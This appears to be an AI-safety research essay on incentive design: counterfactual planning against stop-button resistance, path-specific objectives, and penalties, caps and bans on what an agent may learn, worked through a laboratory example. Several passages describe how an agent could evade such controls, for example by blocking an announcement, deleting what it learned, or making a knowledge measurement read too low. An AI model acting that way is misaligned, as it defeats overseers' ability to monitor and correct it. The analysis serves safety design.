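Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes removing this incentive with two diagrams. The first, the learning world, represents the real agent, its surroundings and the growing record from which it learns to predict what will happen. The second, the planning world, is a model the agent builds from those predictions, with deliberate changes by the designers. The agent finds the best policy in the planning world and follows it in the real one. In one design, a stop button halts the real agent but has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to stop people from pressing it.

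In the laboratory example, designers could build the planning world from the current graph and replace the restricted beliefs in it. New data would update the graph between decisions, but the planning world would have no arrow from an action to the graph. The agent would ignore the 4.4 bits it stands to lose, and would neither avoid the revealing experiment nor seek it out.

The agent's actions would still determine which data the real system collects. If it always chose TEST, nobody would learn what CALIBRATE reveals, so designers would need to schedule some experiments themselves. The separation also doesn't make the predictions accurate. Holtman lists "learning system failure" among the remaining dangers, in which the planning world misrepresents the real one in a way that makes a harmful action look best. Holtman concludes that no technique can provably reduce this risk to zero and recommends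 several independent safety mechanisms.

### Whether capable agents will have good causal models

A more optimistic argument is that an agent capable enough to cause concern must already understand cause and effect, so designers could take the causal graph from the agent.

Richens and Everitt prove a version of the premise. They consider an agent that makes good decisions after any of a large set of known changes to its environment, including changes to variables it cannot observe. In the proof, they present the agent with random mixtures of these changes and find the mixtures at which its decision switches. If the agent is optimal, these switching points are almost always enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility. For example, if a doctor moves to a ward where all patients have had an unfamiliar treatment and still assesses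 their risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

For slightly suboptimal agents, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall from optimal. The reconstructed graph may also omit weak arrows. For a path-specific objective, a missing arrow is more dangerous than an extra one, because it can restore an incentive the objective was meant to remove, while an extra arrow only prevents some permitted learning.

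The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, as in image classification. This assumption fails for an exploring agent, which chooses what it will observe, and for the laboratory agent, whose decision affects its reward through M and K_F. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but their proof does not cover them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover agents that act on their environment. Their agent observes the whole state and pursues goals made of up to n steps. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance. They offer it choices such as "this action will succeed at most k times in n attempts" or "it will succeed more often than that", and the value of k at which it changes its answer shows what probability it is acting on. If P is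 the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.075. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability. The agent may therefore perform well without learning that the event can happen. If a label reveals the donor on one sample in a hundred, the recovered model might omit the link between them.

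Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimises only the immediate next state needs no model of the environment, so nothing can be recovered from its policy. Short planning horizons, which MONA uses to remove some incentives, would therefore make this source of causal knowledge less reliable.

Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and cannot see the whole state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance only on average over a set of tasks, and shows that agents facing hidden states need a memory that works like a belief.

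### Why an accurate model need not match the designers' graph

Even a perfect model of what each action leads to can leave the causal graph undetermined. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two parts, X and Y, that change in the same time step. Almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible both with X causing Y and with Y causing X, and an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is right. If the laboratory agent's note and its belief about the donor change in the same step, we could not tell from its skill which way the arrow between them runs, and reversing that arrow restored PROBE's full bit.

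Nayebi proves that knowing the exact effects of actions is not enough to answer questions that combine the results of two different actions on the same occasion. Computing a path-specific score can require answering such a question. Carey makes a similar point about incentives in general, and adds that any causal knowledge an agent has may be spread over millions of weights, where designers cannot easily read or change it.

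The agent may also divide the world into different variables than its designers do. Nayebi notes that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish internal states that its goals never test. An agent using CALIBRATE needs to know only that one setting means "read the result as is" and the other means "reverse it", so it can earn 0.714 bits without any concept of a donor. Designers who inspected its model would find an accurate account of how the setting relates to the assay, and nothing labelled as restricted. Yet anyone who knew which acidity belonged to which donor could identify the donor from the agent's records.

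An agent's model can also be wrong. Bellot and colleagues say there is no reason in principle to expect it to match reality, and they have to assume that it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the training environment. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that researchers in causal reinforcement learning mostly take for granted that the agent's knowledge matches the environment. These theorems make it reasonable to look for causal knowledge inside capable agents, but designers would still have to check what they found against the laboratory itself.

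### Bounding the damage

Sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) applied it to a causal definition of fairness, under which a prediction about a person should not change if their race or sex had been different. For a given strength of hidden common cause, the method finds the largest possible violation of this definition. Predictors trained to be fair under the assumed causal graph degraded less than ordinary predictors, even when the hidden influence was strong.

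*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) covers more kinds of error. It treats the population as a mixture, in which hidden common causes may operate only in a part with weight θ. Applying its formulas to the clinic's records, where treatment 1 looks better, we find that treatment 1 remains better in every model that fits the records as long as θ is below 0.2. At 0.2 the ranking can reverse, because that part of the population is then large enough to contain every patient who received treatment 0. The ranking is therefore unreliable if physicians might have chosen treatments by age for a fifth of patients.

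Choosing θ is difficult, but *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) derives bounds that don't require it. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) bounds the proportion of people harmed along a particular path when we know how common each outcome is but not which outcomes would occur together in the same person.

Sensitivity analysis can bound the effect of the error in CALIBRATE. If designers are confident that the setting matches the donor in no more than 60% of samples, knowing the donor can add at most 0.029 bits to the agent's score. The agent still prefers TEST as long as the match rate is no more than 80%. These bounds do not restore the guarantee, because the incentive exists whenever the setting carries any information about the donor, and they apply only to a connection that someone has thought of.

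### Testing the arrows

Designers can look for a missing path by changing the donor and keeping everything else the same, as the MONA paper did with nationality on loan applications. If the setting changes with the donor, the setting needs restricting. This test detects the version of CALIBRATE that measures acidity but misses the seasonal version, because the donor has no effect on the setting there.

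A more direct test is to train a separate program to guess the donor from everything the agent has stored. The program should guess after the agent acts but before the assay, when it would be right 50% of the time after WAIT or TEST and 95% after CALIBRATE, whatever the reason for the correlation. After the assay, TEST's side effect would raise the program's accuracy after TEST to 80%, making the comparison harder to interpret. Because the program is separate, the test also doesn't require the agent to have a concept of the donor.

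Strong connections are easy to find this way, but weak ones take a lot of data. To distinguish a match rate of 55% from chance by two standard errors, designers need about 400 samples. They also have to test variables in combination, because the rack and the day of the week together identify the donor, even though neither gives any information about the donor alone. Ten stored variables have 1,023 possible combinations. A flexible program can consider many at once, but if it fails to guess the donor, there may still be a connection that it missed.

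### Scoring under several candidate graphs

When the data cannot show which graph is correct, designers can calculate each action's score under every candidate. Suppose C is an ordinary setting in one graph and restricted in another. CALIBRATE with q = 0.95 scores 0.714 bits under the first and 0 under the second, while TEST scores 0.278 bits under both.

Averaging the scores is a weak safeguard. If the designers assign probability p to the second graph, CALIBRATE's average is 0.714 × (1 − p), which is higher than TEST's as long as p is below 0.61. The designers could therefore believe that the setting probably reveals the donor and still have an agent that chooses CALIBRATE.

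If the designer instead uses each action's lowest score across the candidate graphs, CALIBRATE scores 0 and the agent chooses TEST. As long as the true graph is among the candidates, no action can then score more than it would under the true graph. This cautious rule credits an action only with the gain that every compatible graph permits. Park and Lee use the reverse rule for efficient exploration, keeping any action that might be best under some compatible graph.

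This caution limits the agent more as the list of candidate graphs grows. If someone adds a third graph in which TEST's reading might also reveal the donor, TEST's lowest score falls to 0 as well. With a penalty for each test, the agent's best action is then to WAIT, so it learns nothing about S until the designers can rule out that graph.

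## Comparison with penalties, caps and bans on restricted knowledge

The path-specific objective gives the laboratory agent no reward for reading the donor's identity, but it requires a causal graph and does not limit what TEST incidentally reveals. Designers could instead penalize the agent for whatever it learns about the donor, cap how much it may learn, or ban the actions that reveal the donor.

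### Charging for knowledge of the donor

With a penalty, an action's score is the information gained about S minus a weight w times the information gained about F. The scores below for the three actions count everything the agent knows once it has the assay result.

| Action | Gain about S (bits) | Gain about F (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TEST | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278(1 − w) |
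| PROBE | 1 | 1 | 1 − w |

No weight w makes the agent strictly prefer TEST, the action its designers want. If w is below 1, PROBE scores highest. If w is above 1, TEST and PROBE both score below zero, so the agent waits. If w is exactly 1, all three actions tie.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example with the same pattern. We want to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos x + c sin x. For any c below 1 the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1 it is 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. No value of c produces the right answer, which lies between 0 and π/2.

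A fixed penalty weight can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the available options. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes the same limit for agents trained with a range of penalty weights. In the laboratory, the three actions lie on a straight line because the assay shows whether S and F match, so each action is as informative about S as it is about F. TEST is in the middle of that line, so it can tie for the best score but can never be the only best action.

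Small changes to the example give the penalty a range of weights that work.

| Change to the example | Weights at which TEST is best |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| The agent may leave the assay unread | Above 0.722 |
| The assay is wrong 10% of the time | 0.306 to 1.605 |
| The penalty is w times the square of the gain about F | 0.782 to 3.596 |

An agent that skips the assay still gets 0.278 bits about S from TEST and learns nothing about the donor. An unreliable assay weakens the link between the two facts, so TEST reveals only 0.173 bits about F, while PROBE still reveals 1 bit. Squaring the leak penalizes large leaks disproportionately.

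Penalties work best when the permitted action does no harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty would be enough in the barging example. The long path earns 1 and hurts nobody, so any penalty above 9 would stop the agent pushing the person into the river. They intend path-specific objectives for delicate variables, for which a suitable reward is hard to write. Knowledge of the donor can be measured in bits, but the number of bits doesn't show how much harm the knowledge could do.

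Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, designers have to find it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to keep no more than half of its connections, and finding an acceptable penalty weight took seven full training runs.

### Penalising changes in users' preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty of this kind on simulated users. An angle represented each user's preferences, starting near 130° and changing in response to the content on offer. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them there, and one trained by reinforcement learning did.

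The researchers compared these preference shifts with two references they considered relatively safe: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had shown random content. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of engagement measured under the user's current preferences and under each reference.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random content | Sum |
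|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced ordinary engagement by about 30%. The large rise in the sum is unsurprising, since the second recommender was trained to maximise it. A more useful finding is that the method tolerated an imperfect model of users. When the researchers trained recommenders on a model learned from logged choices and evaluated them on the original simulated users, the penalised one scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. Carroll and colleagues caution that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users may change in more complicated ways.

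This objective is a hybrid of an impact measure and a path-specific objective, and *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), lists the paper under both. Two of the objective's three terms score recommendations using preferences the recommender did not cause, which resembles replacing a delicate variable with its baseline. But the third term still rewards engagement that comes from changed preferences. The other two terms also score items that users picked after their preferences had changed, so some influence remains in all three.

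In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for systems that can change what people want. They grouped the 2022 penalty with Farquhar and colleagues' method, as objectives that judge outcomes by the preferences a person would have had without the system. In their example of how this can go wrong, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the system, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. A system that judges by those preferences pushes him into poetry, which changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

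This does not contradict the proof about instrumental control incentives, because the system gets no reward from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of giving him what he wanted. The 2024 paper counts such side effects as incentives too, much like Carey's impact incentive with doing nothing as the baseline. The paper also tests a strict rule that forbids any change from that baseline. In most of its examples, the best policy permitted by the rule is to do nothing.

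### Avoiding change and not seeking it

The 2022 penalty belongs to a wider family called impact measures. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* writes their general form as

reward = task reward − λ × distance from a baseline

where λ is a weight. One measure of distance counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Another, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty on donor knowledge has the same form, with ignorance of F as the baseline.

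An impact measure penalises a change regardless of the agent's reason for causing it, whereas a path-specific objective removes the reward for causing it. Suppose the laboratory is about to announce who the donor is. If the baseline is the agent's initial ignorance, a penalised agent can avoid the penalty by blocking the announcement. A path-specific agent with the same fixed baseline is indifferent to the announcement, because its score doesn't depend on what it actually knows about F.

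Impact measures also tend to make agents passive. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that when ordinary actions have large and unpredictable effects, the agent either does nothing or has a penalty weight so low that it may cause harm. The same problem arises in the original laboratory, where the agent chooses WAIT if w is above 1 and PROBE if it is below 1. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures apply mainly to relatively simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require observable environment states.

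### Capping what the agent may learn

A cap sets a maximum on the agent's information about F, whatever its source. In the laboratory, any cap from 0.278 bits up to just under 1 bit per sample rules out PROBE and leaves TEST as the best action. A cap of 0.1 bits rules out TEST too, so the agent would need a test with an error rate of about 0.316 (1 − H(0.316) = 0.1). Designers could produce one by flipping a random 19% of TEST's readings, but the agent would then learn only 0.1 bits about S.

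No better test would avoid this loss. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, study how much of some useful data Y a person can release while revealing at most ε bits about private data X. The most they can release lies between two bounds:

ε × H(Y) / I(X; Y) ≤ information released about Y ≤ H(Y | X) + ε

Let S be the useful fact and F the private one. Once the assay result is known, each determines the other, so H(S) and I(F; S) are both 1 bit and H(S | F) is 0. Both bounds then equal ε, so the cap on restricted knowledge also caps permitted knowledge. If the assay is wrong 10% of the time, the lower bound for a cap of 0.1 bits rises to 0.188 bits. An agent avoids the trade-off if it is allowed to leave the assay unread.

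It matters whether the cap applies to every sample or only on average. Asoodeh and colleagues reach their lower bound by releasing all the data a random fraction of the time and nothing otherwise. The laboratory agent could do the same by choosing PROBE for 10% of samples and WAIT for the rest. Its average leak and average gain about S would both be 0.1 bits, as with the noisier test, but it would know one donor in ten for certain. Many training methods enforce only an average. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study on controlling heating and cooling, describes a common method that raises the penalty weight whenever the average violation exceeds a threshold.

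A cap in bits does limit what anyone could do with the leaked knowledge. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) prove that if someone guesses the private data and a bad guess carries a loss of at most L, then I nats of information (one bit is 0.693 nats) reduce the expected loss by at most 2√2 × L × √I. For a cap of 0.1 bits, the bound is 0.74L. The bound holds for any bounded loss but can be very loose. If naming the wrong donor carries a loss of 1, the noisier test raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 68.4%, which reduces the expected loss by only 0.18.

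Designers also have to count everything the agent has ever learned, rather than what remains in its memory. Otherwise the agent could read the donor's identity, combine it with the assay result to work out S, then delete both. It would keep the full bit about S, and because S alone reveals nothing about the donor, it would appear to have learned nothing restricted. A penalty has the same loophole, but the path-specific objective does not.

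Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a cap on how much a system shifts a person's preferences, with one limit on the total shift and another on the shift at any step. They measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The same formula applied to beliefs would register no shift from PROBE, because PROBE moves the agent's belief about F to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expected belief stays at 1/2, as under WAIT. A cap on knowledge has to measure how far the belief moves in each outcome and then average the results, as information gain does.

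It is easier to hold designers to a cap than to a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is a claim others can check, and that relaxing it is a visible change to the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

### Banning the actions that reveal it

If PROBE is banned, the agent chooses between WAIT, which scores 0, and TEST, which scores 0.278 bits, so it picks TEST, as it does under the path-specific objective. The path-specific objective gives TEST and the combined action BOTH the same score, but a ban on PROBE breaks this tie by excluding BOTH.

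The ban works only if the list includes every action that reveals the donor. Suppose the laboratory installs a freezer log that names donors. Opening it changes K_F, so the path-specific objective gives no credit for what the agent infers from it, even if nobody has heard of the log. The ban doesn't cover the log until somebody adds it to the list. Neither rule covers CALIBRATE as long as its designers think the setting is harmless, because it is missing from both the list and the restricted nodes.

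Bans can also forbid too much. If the label that names the donor also gives the sample's expiry date, a ban on reading labels keeps the agent from learning either fact. A path-specific objective could reward the agent for learning the date without rewarding it for learning the name, provided that the agent's memory stores the two separately.

Designers can replace the list with a model that predicts which actions will meet a requirement. The heating study also tests this method, which moves the controller's chosen action into the predicted set before carrying it out. A laboratory version could block any action predicted to reveal more than half a bit about F. It would cover new actions without anyone listing them, but its reliability would depend on how well the model predicted their effects.

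| Rule | What designers must know | Accidental learning about the donor | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | A causal graph and a default action | Allows it | A missing path restores the reward |
| Penalty | A measure of knowledge and a suitable weight | Charges for it | The agent may probe, stop working or fool the measure |
| Cap | A measure of knowledge and a limit | Counts it towards the limit | It can block permitted learning, and an average cap allows some probing |
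| Ban | Every action that reveals the donor | Allows it through unlisted actions | The agent finds an action nobody listed |

### A path-specific objective with a cap

The objective and the cap correct different faults, so designers could use both by maximising the path-specific score among actions that stay within the cap.

The path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to use its allowance for probing. If an average cap of 0.5 bits were the only restriction, the agent would do best by choosing PROBE for 31% of samples and TEST for the rest, because this uses the whole allowance. With the path-specific score, it would always choose TEST. At a cap of 0.1 bits, the noisier test would score 0.1, while probing one sample in ten would score 0.

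The cap limits the damage from a mistake in the graph. When CALIBRATE's setting matches the donor in 95% of samples, it scores 0.714 bits but also reveals 0.714 bits about the donor, so a cap of 0.3 bits per sample blocks it. Designers could detect this leak with the separate program that guesses the donor from the agent's stored data. The cap still allows smaller leaks. A setting that matches in 81% of samples reveals just under 0.3 bits and scores slightly more than TEST, so the agent would choose it.

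Over a longer run, the cap gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the measurement of its knowledge, even though it has none on K_F. Suppose the limit is 0.3 bits per donor and the agent has several samples from the same person. One ordinary TEST, followed by the assay, uses 0.278 bits. A second would bring the total to 0.461 bits, so the cap forbids it. If the agent could make the measurement read too low, it could run more tests and earn more permitted reward.

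Designers can remove this incentive by treating the measurement as another restricted node and scoring actions as if the allowance never ran out. The agent then has no reason to hide what it knows, but it also has no reason to save its allowance for a better test. If today's test has an error rate of 0.3 and tomorrow's has 0.2, the agent runs today's and gains 0.119 bits. The cap then blocks tomorrow's test, which alone would have given 0.278 bits about S, because running both would bring the leak to 0.355 bits. This waste is usually preferable to an agent that benefits from hiding its knowledge, because a cap is useless if the agent can falsify the measurement it relies on.
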